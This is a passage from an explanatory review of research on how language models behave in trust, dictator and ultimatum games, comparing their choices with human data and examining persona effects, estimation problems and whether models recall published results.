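| Took a gamble with a 46% chance of winning | 29% | 21% |

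Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 closely matches human trust behavior. They judged this mostly by whether a change to the game moved GPT-4's choices in the same direction as people's. GPT-4 meets that standard in the first two rows, because it sent more when money could come back.

However, GPT-4 sent only $0.60 more when the partner could repay, so Cox's method would classify 9% of its transfer as trust, compared with 39% for people. The $0.60 difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05) in a one-tailed test, which can detect only a change in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The partner's gender had a slightly larger effect than whether the partner could repay. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than usual when the prompt described the partner as a woman and $0.21 less when it described a man.

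GPT-4 gave an average of $6.30 even when it could get nothing back. If the partner started with nothing, this left GPT-4 with $3.70 and the partner with $18.90, whereas a gift of $2.50 would have made them equal. The personas may have contributed to this generosity, since the published examples include a "compassionate and caring" paediatrician and a police officer devoted to his community. In Mei and colleagues' study, which used no personas, GPT-4 usually sent half as investor.

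GPT-4 did respond to the odds of repayment. In one version, both players got $10 if the investor declined to rely on the partner. If she relied on him, he would cooperate with probability p, leaving each with $15, or else leave her with $8 and take $22. A selfish investor who is indifferent to risk should rely on him when

15p + 8(1 − p) > 10,

which means when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. Someone who wanted the largest possible total would rely on him at any p, since that raises the total from $20 to $30. As p rose from 10% to 100%, GPT-4's personas became more willing to rely on the partner, and their curve was the closest to the human one. The police officer, for example, declined at 10% and accepted at 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003 showed a similar rise, but Vicuna 13B did not. This is better evidence than the transfers that GPT-4 took its own payoff into account.

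The gambles at 46% are harder to interpret. In both, the investor could take a sure $5 or a 46% chance of $10, worth $4.60 on average. GPT-4 preferred the gamble that relied on a person, which Xie and colleagues attribute to a human-like "prosocial preference" for trusting people over chance. But that gamble also gave the other person $15.40 on average, and he got nothing if the investor took the sure $5. A generous player might give up 40 cents on average to benefit him without trusting him at all.

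Xie and colleagues also use the written reasoning as evidence that the amounts weren't random. A persona who believed in the goodness of humanity sent $10, while an analyst who worried that they knew nothing about their partner sent $5. GPT-4 wrote about faith in people in the trust game, and about fairness and kindness in the dictator version. It evidently distinguished between the games, yet the amounts hardly changed.

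Sixteen pairs of GPT-4 personas then played repeated trust games. Xie and colleagues looked for three patterns they had seen in human play: trustees usually return more than the investor sent, they return a fairly steady share of what they receive until the last round, and the amounts don't change sharply between rounds. GPT-4 showed these patterns in 14, 14 and 16 of the 16 pairs, respectively, and GPT-3.5 in 10, 9 and 7. But a program that sent $5 and returned $7.50 in every round, whatever its partner did, would pass all three tests.

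At least one GPT-4 investor did respond to its partner's behavior, raising its transfer from $7 to $8 because the partner kept returning half of the tripled money. After receiving $21, the trustee returned $10.50 and wrote that both players would now have $10.50, overlooking the $3 the investor had kept. The investor actually had $13.50. GPT-4 had made much the same mistake when it played the trustee in Mei and colleagues' study.

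### Similar openings, different repayments

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), Ou, Eikmans and colleagues tested the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (since renamed Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. These versions, too, are far weaker than current models. Each model played with no persona, as a selfish player and as an unselfish player, without the detailed biographies.

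Both players started with 12 points. The sender could transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the receiver could return any part of his new total. The one-shot game had one round, and the repeated game had six rounds with the same partner. Each model made the moves for both players, and the researchers collected 600 to 700 one-shot games and 330 to 500 repeated games for each combination of model and persona.

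The human data came from an experiment with 82 women. For the comparison with personas, the researchers classed women who had given less than 5 of 50 units in a dictator game as selfish, and those who had given at least 15 as unselfish.

Each cell below gives the average share of points sent, then the share returned. Some of the models' shares are calculated from the percentage differences between models and people that Ou and colleagues report. The repeated-game figures are from the first round.

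| Persona and game | People | ChatGPT-4 | Claude | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one-shot | about 50%, 17% | about 50%, 32% | about 50%, 23% | about 50%, 27% |
| None, repeated | over 60%, 34% | about 50%, 51% | over 60%, 21% | about 50%, 17% |
| Selfish, one-shot | 49%, 18% | 23%, 7% | 20%, 0% | 49%, 17% |
| Selfish, repeated | 52%, 28% | 35%, 19% | 66%, 0% | 52%, 9% |
| Unselfish, one-shot | 66%, 20% | 73%, 50% | 87%, 38% | 66%, 37% |
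| Unselfish, repeated | about 75%, 37% | about 75%, 53% | about 75%, 29% | 56%, 32% |

In the one-shot game without a persona, the models sent about as much as people did on average, but people's transfers varied about twice as much as any model's. Models and people differed more in how much they repaid. If the sender transfers 8 points, the receiver holds 36. A receiver who returns 17% of that, the human rate, gives back about 6 points and leaves the sender with a loss of 2, while one who returns 32%, ChatGPT-4's rate, gives back 11.5 and leaves the sender with a gain of 3.5.

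People returned twice as much when they knew they would meet the same partner again, which makes sense because a generous first return encourages the next transfer. ChatGPT-4 also returned more in the repeated game, but Bard returned less and Claude about the same. ChatGPT-4's 51% was again more than fairness required. The players would have ended up equal if the receiver had returned 33% of his points after a transfer of 4, 44% after 8 and 50% after 12.

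Changing the persona affected the models' choices about 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model. But the personas weren't always coherent. As a selfish sender, Claude sent 66% in the first round of the repeated game, although as a selfish receiver it returned nothing. In a third version, where a die roll after each round could end the game early, the selfish Claude sent only 18%.

People and models differed most in the later rounds. Ou and colleagues estimated how much players' choices depended on what their partner had just done. An estimate of 1 means that when the partner's share rises by 10 percentage points, the player's own share does too.

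| Player without a persona | Sender's response to returns | Receiver's response to transfers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.43 | 0.32 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Claude | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Bard | −0.05 | 0.03 |

If a partner returned 40% instead of 30%, a human sender would transfer about 1.7 more of her 12 points in the next round, an increase of 14 percentage points. ChatGPT-4 would transfer 0.04 points more, and Claude would transfer less. Selfish and unselfish people sent different amounts but responded about equally strongly to what their partner returned.

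### Why the models responded so little

A model playing the investor can match people's first transfers with a stock answer of half, which is a common opening among people and an obvious choice when nothing is known about the partner. Repayment can also follow a stock rule, such as "return half". But to send less after a stingy return than after a generous one, a model has to use the history of the game.

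A model that responds to its partner isn't necessarily kind. It may have learned tit-for-tat and similar strategies from human text, and even a selfish player may repay generously so that its partner keeps sending money. A player who cared only about the partner's welfare might keep giving however the partner behaved, so the weak responses in Ou and colleagues' study don't rule out a prosocial motive. They do suggest that the models weren't playing the game as people do, and they make reciprocity an unlikely explanation for the generous returns.

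The models may also have lost track of the game. Each query asked a model to play five complete repeated games against itself, up to 30 rounds, producing both players' moves and keeping track of the points. Ou and colleagues explained the rules first and corrected wrong answers, but understanding the rules is easier than keeping track of the moves and points. Claude's erratic transfers as a selfish player look more like confusion than a preference. And since the same model played both sides and varied its choices little, it rarely had to respond to an unexpected move.

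A simple inability to respond doesn't explain all of the results, though. In the version with the die, ChatGPT-4 as an unselfish receiver responded to transfers almost as strongly (0.28) as people did in the repeated game (0.32), but in the ordinary repeated game the same persona's response was 0.03. Ou and colleagues conclude that such responses were mostly random and not a stable trait. Xie and colleagues' prompts stated the previous round's amounts, which probably helped GPT-4 notice that its partner kept returning half.

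A better test would state the full history in the prompt and use a partner whose behavior the experimenter controls. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) partly does this by pairing model investors with trustees who follow fixed strategies over several rounds.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied what models expect trustees to do. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they gave 20 models the records of five past exchanges and asked what share the next trustee would return. A program then generated five new exchanges in which each dollar's chance of being returned equaled the model's answer, and the next prompt used these as its records. After up to 30 repetitions, the starting records no longer affected the answers, which reflected the model's own expectation.

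Each model played a researcher predicting how much a trustee would return. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution, in which trustees return 37% on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns, and the predictions of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two peaks. Because the models were predicting someone else's behavior, a human-like answer shows knowledge of people, not trustworthiness.

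Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the trustee after seeing one past exchange. They predicted its returns by combining that exchange with a prior expectation. The predictions correlated with the actual returns at 0.82 when they used GPT-4.1's own expectation, and at 0.79 when they treated every share as equally likely beforehand. Since its own expectation added little, GPT-4.1 was probably copying the trustee in the example, which would be a response to history but not a way of repaying an investor.

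In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) came closer to the better test. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about the people who use AI assistants. One copy's documents portrayed users as mostly trying to help others, and another's portrayed them as mostly exploiting others. Each copy then played the investor, starting with $10. In some versions of the game, the prompt listed three or ten of the partner's past exchanges, so the model didn't have to remember or invent the partner's moves.

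Both copies adjusted what they sent to the partner's record. After ten exchanges in which the partner had repaid well, the copy trained on helpful users sent a person about $8.60 and the other sent $7.30. After three exchanges in which the partner had kept nearly everything, both sent nothing. They responded to the partner's behavior much more clearly than ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard did without personas, although they were given a written record of that behavior and didn't have to follow a live game.

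But with ten bad exchanges instead of three, the copy trained on helpful users sent $4.30. Neither a selfish investor nor one who wants to reward kindness should send more after seeing more evidence that the partner would keep the money. So the model didn't use the history consistently, even when the prompt supplied all of it.

The copy trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person with the record of ten bad exchanges. The copy sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, although the other participant would still keep whatever the device didn't send back. A selfish investor would treat the two cases alike, because the same record gives reason to expect the same poor return. The copy was therefore refusing to trust the person in particular, much as a responder in the ultimatum game may reject a bad offer to punish the proposer. The differences in trust between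 the copies largely remained when the researchers steered emotion-related activity inside the model.

Kumar and colleagues also asked the models how much they expected back if they sent all $10. After the same training, the copy of OLMo 3.1 32B that had read about helpful users expected $12.60 from a stranger, and the copy that had read about exploitative users expected $13.20. Both amounts exceed $10, so a selfish investor who was indifferent to risk would send everything in either case. The first copy sent $3.40, and the second sent $1.10.

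## Dictator games reworded, and estimates of inequality aversion

A dictator, unlike an investor in the trust game, can expect nothing in return, so economists often use her choices to estimate how much she dislikes inequality. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) did the same for language models and concluded that most of them dislike inequality more than people do. When they reworded the game, many of the models became much less generous.

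### A dictator game with a harmless veto

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. In their unusual version of the dictator game, Player B may reject the share of the pot that Player A offers, but A then keeps everything. Since rejection can't hurt A, a selfish A offers nothing, as in the ordinary game.

For comparison, eight of the models also played a "pie game", in which A divides the pot into two accounts and B chooses one. Even a selfish A divides the pot equally, because B would take the larger account. All eight models split the pot about equally.

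The dictator game came in three versions. In the first, the model divided the pot between itself and the user. In the second, it played as Player A against Player B. In the third, it advised Player A, and the prompt added that A wanted as many points as possible. Each model gave about 120 answers in total. The table shows the average offers implied by the paper's regressions when the prompt did not ask for an explanation. It also shows estimates of β (dislike of being ahead) and α (dislike of being behind), converted from the logarithms in the paper.

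| Model | Shares with the user | Plays Player A | Advises Player A | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 2% | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% | 1% | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 49% | 49% | 44% | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% | 2.32 | 1.75 |
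| OLMo 2 13B | 51% | 54% | 53% | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 52% | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 30% | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% | 35% | 2.02 | 1.86 |

Gemma 3 clearly responded to the payoffs, since it offered half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game. Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models offered about half as Player A but almost nothing when advising a player who wanted points, which is a sensible response to the instruction.

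OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 recommended giving away about half the points, even though the prompt included Player A's goal of getting as many points as possible. This advice is hard to explain as a preference about how the points are divided, because the models had no payoff and the player's goal was given. It seems more likely to be a stock answer or the result of misunderstanding the game.

The results also don't fit a general tendency to please the user. Mistral Small 3.1 gave 16% to the user but 44% to Player B, and Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi 4 Reasoning also gave the user less than Player B. Only Maverick was much more generous to the user.

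Some models' explanations suggest that they confused the game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 defended a very low offer on the grounds that the user would probably take something rather than nothing. Both arguments are about avoiding rejection, but in this game Player A would have kept the whole pot if the offer had been rejected.

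### How strong is the estimated aversion?

The estimates use the Fehr-Schmidt formula introduced earlier, but Cook and colleagues swap the two letters, so their α is the β used here. They cite averages of 0.42 and 0.49 for people, from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. Every estimate in the table except Maverick's β is more than twice the human average.

Taken literally, the estimates imply that most of the models would, strangely, throw away their own money to avoid having more than the other player. Phi 4's β is 1.48, well above the limit of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. If Phi 4 had $10 and the other player had nothing, its utility would be 10 − 1.48 × 10 = −4.80, so it should prefer that both players get nothing. Eight of the nine models with estimates have a β above 1, but the paper did not test whether any of them would throw money away.

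There is also a problem with the estimation itself. Cook and colleagues assume that a model chooses better options more often, but with some randomness, which they measure by a third number, λ. In their formula, how much more often a model offers 50% than 40% depends only on

(2β − 1) / λ,

and how much more often it offers 50% than 60% depends only on

(1 + 2α) / λ.

The offers therefore determine only two quantities, but the researchers use them to estimate three parameters. For Phi 4, they report a β of 1.48, an α of 1.82 and a λ of about 0.31. A β of 0.99, an α of 0.66 and a λ of 0.16 would predict the same offers with the same frequencies. So would a β of 0.71, an α of zero and an even smaller λ.

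This happens because the pot is fixed. Every dollar that A gives away costs A one dollar and changes the gap between the players by two, so the data can't separate A's interest in money from A's interest in the gap. Collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't help. The paper reports small standard errors for most models, but these measure how much an estimate varies between samples, not how many other values fit equally well. Llama 4 Scout's standard error is large, and the usual 95% range for its β runs from about 0.5 to 14.

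The offers show that β is above 0.5 for a model that usually splits the pot equally and below 0.5 for one that usually gives nothing. Both human averages are below 0.5, so most of these models probably do have a higher β than the average person, if the formula describes them at all. There is little support for the size of the difference or for the comparison of α.

### Inequality aversion or division by two

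A model that always splits $100 equally could have any β above 0.5. It could also have no preference about the other player and just divide by two. Both explanations predict an equal split in every ordinary dictator game, whatever the size of the pot. Cook and colleagues treat the fact that the models offer the same share of any pot as evidence of consistent preferences, but a halving rule would produce the same result.

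Economists call an option that stands out a focal point, and the even split is an obvious one. In their working paper *Uncovering the fairness of AI* (2025), Dodivers and Rafaï consider focal points alongside inequality aversion and altruism in analysing GPT's dictator choices. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a game in which giving half does not leave both players with equal payoffs.

The simplest way is to put a multiplier on the gift, as in the earlier examples. If the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar given, that dollar narrows the gap by 1 + m. An inequality-averse dictator gives only if

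β > 1 / (1 + m),

and she then gives the same fraction, 1 / (1 + m), of her money, which leaves both players with equal amounts. With $100 to divide, the explanations predict different gifts:

| Recipient gets, per $1 given | Inequality-averse dictator | β needed for that gift | Dictator who halves | Dictator who maximises the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $20, leaving both with $80 | Above 0.20 | $50 | $100 |
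| $1 | $50, leaving both with $50 | Above 0.50 | $50 | Any amount |
| $0.50 | $66.67, leaving both with $33.33 | Above 0.67 | $50 | Nothing |
| $0.10 | $90.91, leaving both with $9.09 | Above 0.91 | $50 | Nothing |

The $4 game distinguishes splitting the money in half from wanting equal outcomes. The two games in which gifts shrink also help measure β. A dictator with a β of 0.6 would give nothing in either, while one with a β of 0.8 would give $66.67 in the 50-cent game and nothing in the 10-cent game. If Cook and colleagues' estimates were right, eight of their nine models would give away $90.91 in the 10-cent game, leaving both players with $9.09. That would be remarkable, and a few hundred prompts would be enough to test for it.

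In every version of the game that Cook and colleagues ran, the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, so their results can't rule out a halving rule. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) does include the $4 version among its prompts.

Another approach is to offer only unequal splits, so that halving the money is not an option. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) uses choices from experiments by Charness and Rabin. In one, the dictator can take 600 and leave 400, or take 300 and leave 700. Both a selfish dictator and almost any inequality-averse one would take the 600, so this choice does not distinguish between them any better than an ordinary dictator game does. A choice between 700 for the dictator with 300 for the recipient, and 500 with 450, would be more informative, since only a dictator with a β above 0.57 would take the 500.

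### Masks, personas and a control vector

Cook and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices in three ways. One, which they call prompt masking, keeps the arithmetic of the game but changes the story. In one version, the user has returned from Japan with yen that a currency service will exchange for their full value in dollars. An acquaintance wants to buy the yen, and the user asks what discount to offer. If the acquaintance refuses, the user still gets the full value, so a selfish seller would offer no discount. In another version, a landlord decides how much to cut the rent of a tenant he could replace at no cost.

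The paper's appendix gives separate regressions for five of the models. This table shows the estimated offers for small pots when the prompt did not ask for an explanation:

| Model | Advises Player A | Advises the landlord | Advises the seller of yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 22% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 26% | 13% |
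| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Most offers fell, and in another version about a foreign exchange trader, OLMo 2's fell below 10%. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the two currency stories. Cook and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the greater social distance in these stories. They also found, from the models' written reasoning, that masking the game made the models rely less on what they knew about research on such games.

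However, the masks also add context, and may replace one familiar answer (half) with another (a typical discount) instead of exposing a selfish preference. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the plain game but suggested a rent cut of 13%, and landlords do sometimes offer cuts of that size. A currency trader, by contrast, has no reason to give an institutional buyer a discount for nothing.

Phi 4's advice about the yen is the oddest result. It recommended that the user give an acquaintance more than half the value of his holiday money. Phi 4 may just have chosen a number near the middle of the 0 to 1 range the prompt asked for. But its answer to the landlord was much lower, so it doesn't always do this.

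In another version of the yen story, the buyer was the user's best friend. The estimated changes from this were all within two percentage points, and none was statistically significant. People are usually more generous to those close to them than to strangers, so a model with a human-like concern for others should probably have offered the friend more.

Personas had less effect than masks on most models. Each model played as 60 fictional Americans from Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas collection, each with a job, an education, a home town and a short character sketch, and gave about 25,000 answers. Differences between personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% for any of the other six models. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant called Kathleen, the persona changed its explanation more than its offer. It offered 45% and justified the amount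 in an accountant's language.

Gemma 3 gave nothing when it played as itself but gave something when it played most of these personas. Its average offer also changed by about 19 percentage points when the persona description was moved between the system prompt, which sets up the conversation, and the user's message. The other models' average offers changed by 3 points or less.

Finally, the researchers steered the models with a control vector, a direction added to a model's internal activity. They derived it from pairs of prompts about the foreign exchange trader that differed only in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent". They applied it at various strengths to Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Steering towards "rational" moved offers towards zero, and steering towards "fair" moved them towards half.

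The shifts were small in the foreign exchange story but considerable in the plain dictator game, even though the researchers had not used that game to find the direction. Even Gemma 3 approached an equal split when they added the direction strongly enough. The result shows that something inside these models affects the offer in both settings. But the direction comes from the words "rational" and "fair", so adding it may work much like adding those words to the prompt. The result doesn't show that the models represent the recipient's welfare.

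### System prompts, units and repeated instructions

Cook and colleagues' masks change the whole story. Other researchers have made much smaller changes to see whether the models' generosity survives them.

In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction to divide $10 with another participant and ran each ten times. They then tried eight variations each of the system prompt, the amount and the unit, changing one of these at a time.

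Most models usually split the money equally under every system prompt. When they didn't, they gave more than half more often than less, except for Qwen, which more often gave less. Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" had little effect on any model but Mixtral. Some of the long prompts that companies use in their own products had a larger effect. Grok's and DeepSeek's system prompts made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini considerably more generous, while Claude's made little difference to any model. The paper plots these shifts but gives no averages, so their direction is clearer than their size. It also lists Llama both among the models that shifted and among those that did not.

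Gemini's answers were the least stable. They varied with the neutral rewordings, and Gemini gave away much more when the prompt abbreviated the currency to "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. DeepSeek and Claude almost always gave close to half. Their stability rules out some kinds of confusion, but it doesn't show that they care about equality, because a model that followed a rule of halving every sum would be just as stable.

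*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) varied personas and settings together. It gave GPT-4o and nine open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families random combinations of age, sex, education, income, personality type and other traits. Both players started with the same amount and the dictator received an extra sum to share, so giving half of it left them equal. Inequality aversion therefore again predicted the same gift as a rule of giving half.

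Each model played 10,000 rounds, but Ma analysed only those in which the model had correctly calculated both players' final amounts. The share of usable rounds ranged from 96% for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to 5% for Qwen2.5 7B, so the results for the weakest models come from a small and possibly unusual part of their answers.

Most of the models gave either nothing or half, with few amounts in between. The personas, though detailed, changed this less than one might expect. Sex, education and marital status each shifted the average gift by a few percentage points at most. A higher household income raised gifts in the Gemma 2 and Llama models but lowered them in the Phi-3 and Qwen models. A higher temperature setting raised gifts in the Llama models and lowered them in GPT-4o.

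None of the personality types had a significant effect on GPT-4o, and none of the demographic traits affected it the way they affect people. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human pattern for personality, and the two larger Llama models came closest for education, income and sex. Ma found no clear relation between a model's size and how closely its choices resembled people's.

Polachek and colleagues tested one of the smallest changes. Their ultimatum game prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version repeated that request near the end. The repetition added no information, but it raised average offers in seven of ten models, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

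They also gave every model two versions of the game, one in which the model already had 493 rupees and one in which it had none. Nine of the ten models offered a smaller share when they had the money, with the largest drops in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5. Inequality aversion predicts no such drop, since a proposer who counts her existing money as part of her lead over the other player should, if anything, offer more. In the original experiment with people in India, prior earnings had no significant effect.

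### People respond to wording too

One reply is that people are also sensitive to wording, and nobody concludes that they have no social preferences. In Capraro and colleagues' all-or-nothing game, the share of people who chose the altruistic option ranged from 5% to 29% depending on a single verb. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests including this effect in the theory by making a player's utility depend on both the money and the emotional tone of the words that describe each action.

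Another example is Polachek and colleagues' instructions, which come from the experiment in India. They were designed to elicit low offers, and told proposers that offering the minimum would earn them the most against a responder who cared only about money. People offered 19% on average, compared with the usual 40% or so. The stakes and the participants were also unusual, so the wording may explain only part of the difference. Given much the same instructions, GPT-5.1 offered 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 37% and DeepSeek-R1 only 4%. Some models may have been less sensitive to the wording here than people were.

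The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to whether a choice reflects a preference. People's choices differed by 24 percentage points between two verbs, more than the 19 points by which Gemma 3's offer shifted when the researchers changed its persona. It is more useful to ask whether the change gave the player a reason to choose differently.

The verb "steal" does give players a reason to change their answer, because it indicates how others would see the act, which matters to anyone who wants to follow a norm or look good. Telling an adviser that Player A wants points is also informative, and it lowered the offers of Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models by more than 40 percentage points. These shifts are among the largest in the research, but they count in the models' favour, because a player who understood the situation would change its answer.

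The abbreviation "BTC", the position of a persona and the repetition of a request give a model no such reason to change its gift. When they do change it, the gift probably depends on something other than the recipient. People might also show small effects of this kind, and none of these papers tested the same trivial changes on people. But it would be surprising if moving a paragraph in the instructions changed the average human gift by a fifth of the pot.

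Some models also fail to respond to changes that should matter. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended an even split to a player who wanted to keep as much as possible, and neither gave a best friend a better price than an acquaintance. These failures are stronger evidence against a human-like motive than sensitivity to trivial wording is, because a person with real concern for others might be swayed by phrasing but would normally take into account who the other person was.

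### What models claim about themselves

Models' ratings of their own altruism are not a reliable guide to how they choose. In a 2025 comparison of 24 models, they rated their altruism at 77.5% on average but chose the altruistic one of two options 65.6% of the time, where random answers would give 50%. Three quarters of the models overestimated their altruism, though the exact gap means little because the ratings and choices are on different scales. All the models also strongly associated altruism with positive words, but the strength of that association did not significantly predict their choices.

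## Recalled results or a response to the payoffs

A model that offers half of the money, or rejects $2 out of $10, may be repeating a published result from its training text. Rewording the game is only a rough check on this, because the model may still recognise the game. Changing the payoffs is a stronger test, because the remembered answer may then cost the player money.

### The argument from data leakage

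Data leakage occurs when a model's training text contains the material that researchers later use to test it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) set out the problem for social experiments in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They were criticising a study of the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and earn points if both pick the same name. Populations of models settled on a shared name, and the study concluded that they had formed a convention spontaneously, as groups of people do. The objection has three premises, which apply just as well to games about dividing money:

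1. The training text contains published accounts of the experiment.
2. The model recognises the experiment from its instructions.
3. A model that recognised the experiment, and did what players are known to do, would play as people play.

If all three are true, recall would produce humanlike play, so such play can't show that a model reached its choice the way people do. The model might still be responding to the game itself, but its results would look humanlike either way.

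Few people would dispute the first premise for famous experiments, although most companies don't publish their training text. To check the second premise, Barrie and Törnberg gave the naming game's instructions to 14 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a successful match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting that everyone would converge on one choice. GPT-4.1 identified the general type of game but not the naming game itself, so its answer is better evidence of knowing the theory than of remembering a particular experiment.

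Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model can recognise the structure of the payoffs whatever the options are called. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would have to invent one that was worth studying and then show that people and models play it alike. Barrie and Törnberg think the problem can't be solved unless researchers control the training text.

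They also point out that something similar happens to people. Economics students, for example, are more likely than others to reach the outcomes theory predicts in coordination games. But a student who learned about the ultimatum game in a lecture still has preferences about money. The third premise can be challenged here, because what a player has read doesn't settle how the player decides.

### Recognising a game without copying the result

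Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the naming game study, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They argue that a model's recognising a game doesn't prove that the remembered result determines its choice, since it may just follow the prompt as written. They admit that this is hard to test conclusively. They also cite prisoner's dilemma experiments in which models played neither like typical people nor like purely rational players.

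Their best defence applies only to the naming game. Theory predicts that a group will agree on a name but doesn't predict which one, so there is no standard answer to recall. In their study, a small group of models that stuck to a different name could also overturn an established convention, which shouldn't happen if each model were following a memorised rule to keep the winning name.

This defence doesn't work for the ultimatum game, because the literature reports how much people typically offer and which offers they reject. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede this in a footnote. In informal tests in early 2024, most of the models they asked about their ultimatum choices replied that they had relied on published research, though such replies are weak evidence of how the models chose.

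In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) ran dictator games that Charness and Rabin had published in 2002, in which the dictator chooses between two fixed allocations. The published results are almost certainly in the training text, yet the models didn't reproduce them. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total, while Llama 3 70B leaned towards its own payoff. In one of the games, 52% of people chose 400 for each player over an alternative with a larger total, whereas each model tended to make the same choice again and again. According to *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), an earlier version of the work had found the same lack of variety in the older text-davinci-003, which always chose the larger total.

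This is good evidence that the models weren't recalling the exact percentages, but weaker evidence against recall in general. Few texts repeat the result of one particular choice between two allocations, but many must mention that people often split money equally or reject low offers. A model that can't reproduce the specific result could still rely on these general findings.

Horton and colleagues also argue that memory need not be a problem. They compare two economics students and think that models often resemble the second. The first has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and gives that answer even when the payoffs change. The second has memorised what an equilibrium is, and so can find one in a new game.

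Some of their evidence supports this. GPT-4, playing people with different politics, judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Left-wing personas objected more than right-wing ones, and did so again in twenty new stories, ten of which GPT-4 had written to try to reverse the pattern. In another test, the researchers combined selfish, inequality-averse and total-maximising personas to fit people's choices in the simple dictator games. The same combinations predicted people's choices in more complicated games with about half the squared error of models without personas. For three of the four models, the best combination contained no inequality-averse personas. The researchers have a commercial interest in such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic, but they have published their code, so others can rerun the experiments.

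The comparison with students suggests testing a model in the responder's role by changing the payoffs so that rejecting an offer becomes profitable. A model that has only memorised that people reject offers below about a third will keep that threshold, while one that understands the game should change it.

### Few models match the human averages

Bin Tareaf ran this test in August 2026, as part of a set of experiments called SILICA. He used twelve open-weight models with between about 4 and 32 billion parameters, all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. He first checked whether they played like people. A model counted as a match in the ultimatum or dictator game if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between its average and the human average was within five percentage points of zero.

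In the dictator game, no model matched the human average of 28%. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen2.5-14B matched the average human offer of 40%. Its average hardly varied between runs of 50 games, which suggests that it offered about 40 points nearly every time, whereas people's offers vary. Six models offered within one point of half, Llama 3.1 8B offered 47% and Qwen2.5-7B offered 60%. The other three offered about a fifth.

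If models were repeating the averages from published meta-analyses, more of their offers should have matched those averages. But half is also a familiar answer from the literature, so the six models that offered half could still have been recalling it. In a separate session, Bin Tareaf tested whether each model could name the game from its instructions. The answers didn't predict how the models played. This weakens one step of the data-leakage argument, that a model which recognises a game will copy the human result.

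He also repeated the naming game and found that part of the apparent recall came from the order of a list. When every player saw the same ten names in the same order, five models always picked the first name, and so agreed from their very first interactions. When each player got its own shuffled list, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to establish a convention, compared with 50 before, which was the minimum his method could detect. A model that always offers 50 out of 100 points may similarly be responding to a feature of the prompt that nobody has varied, rather than recalling a result.

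### A responder who gets 40 points for rejecting

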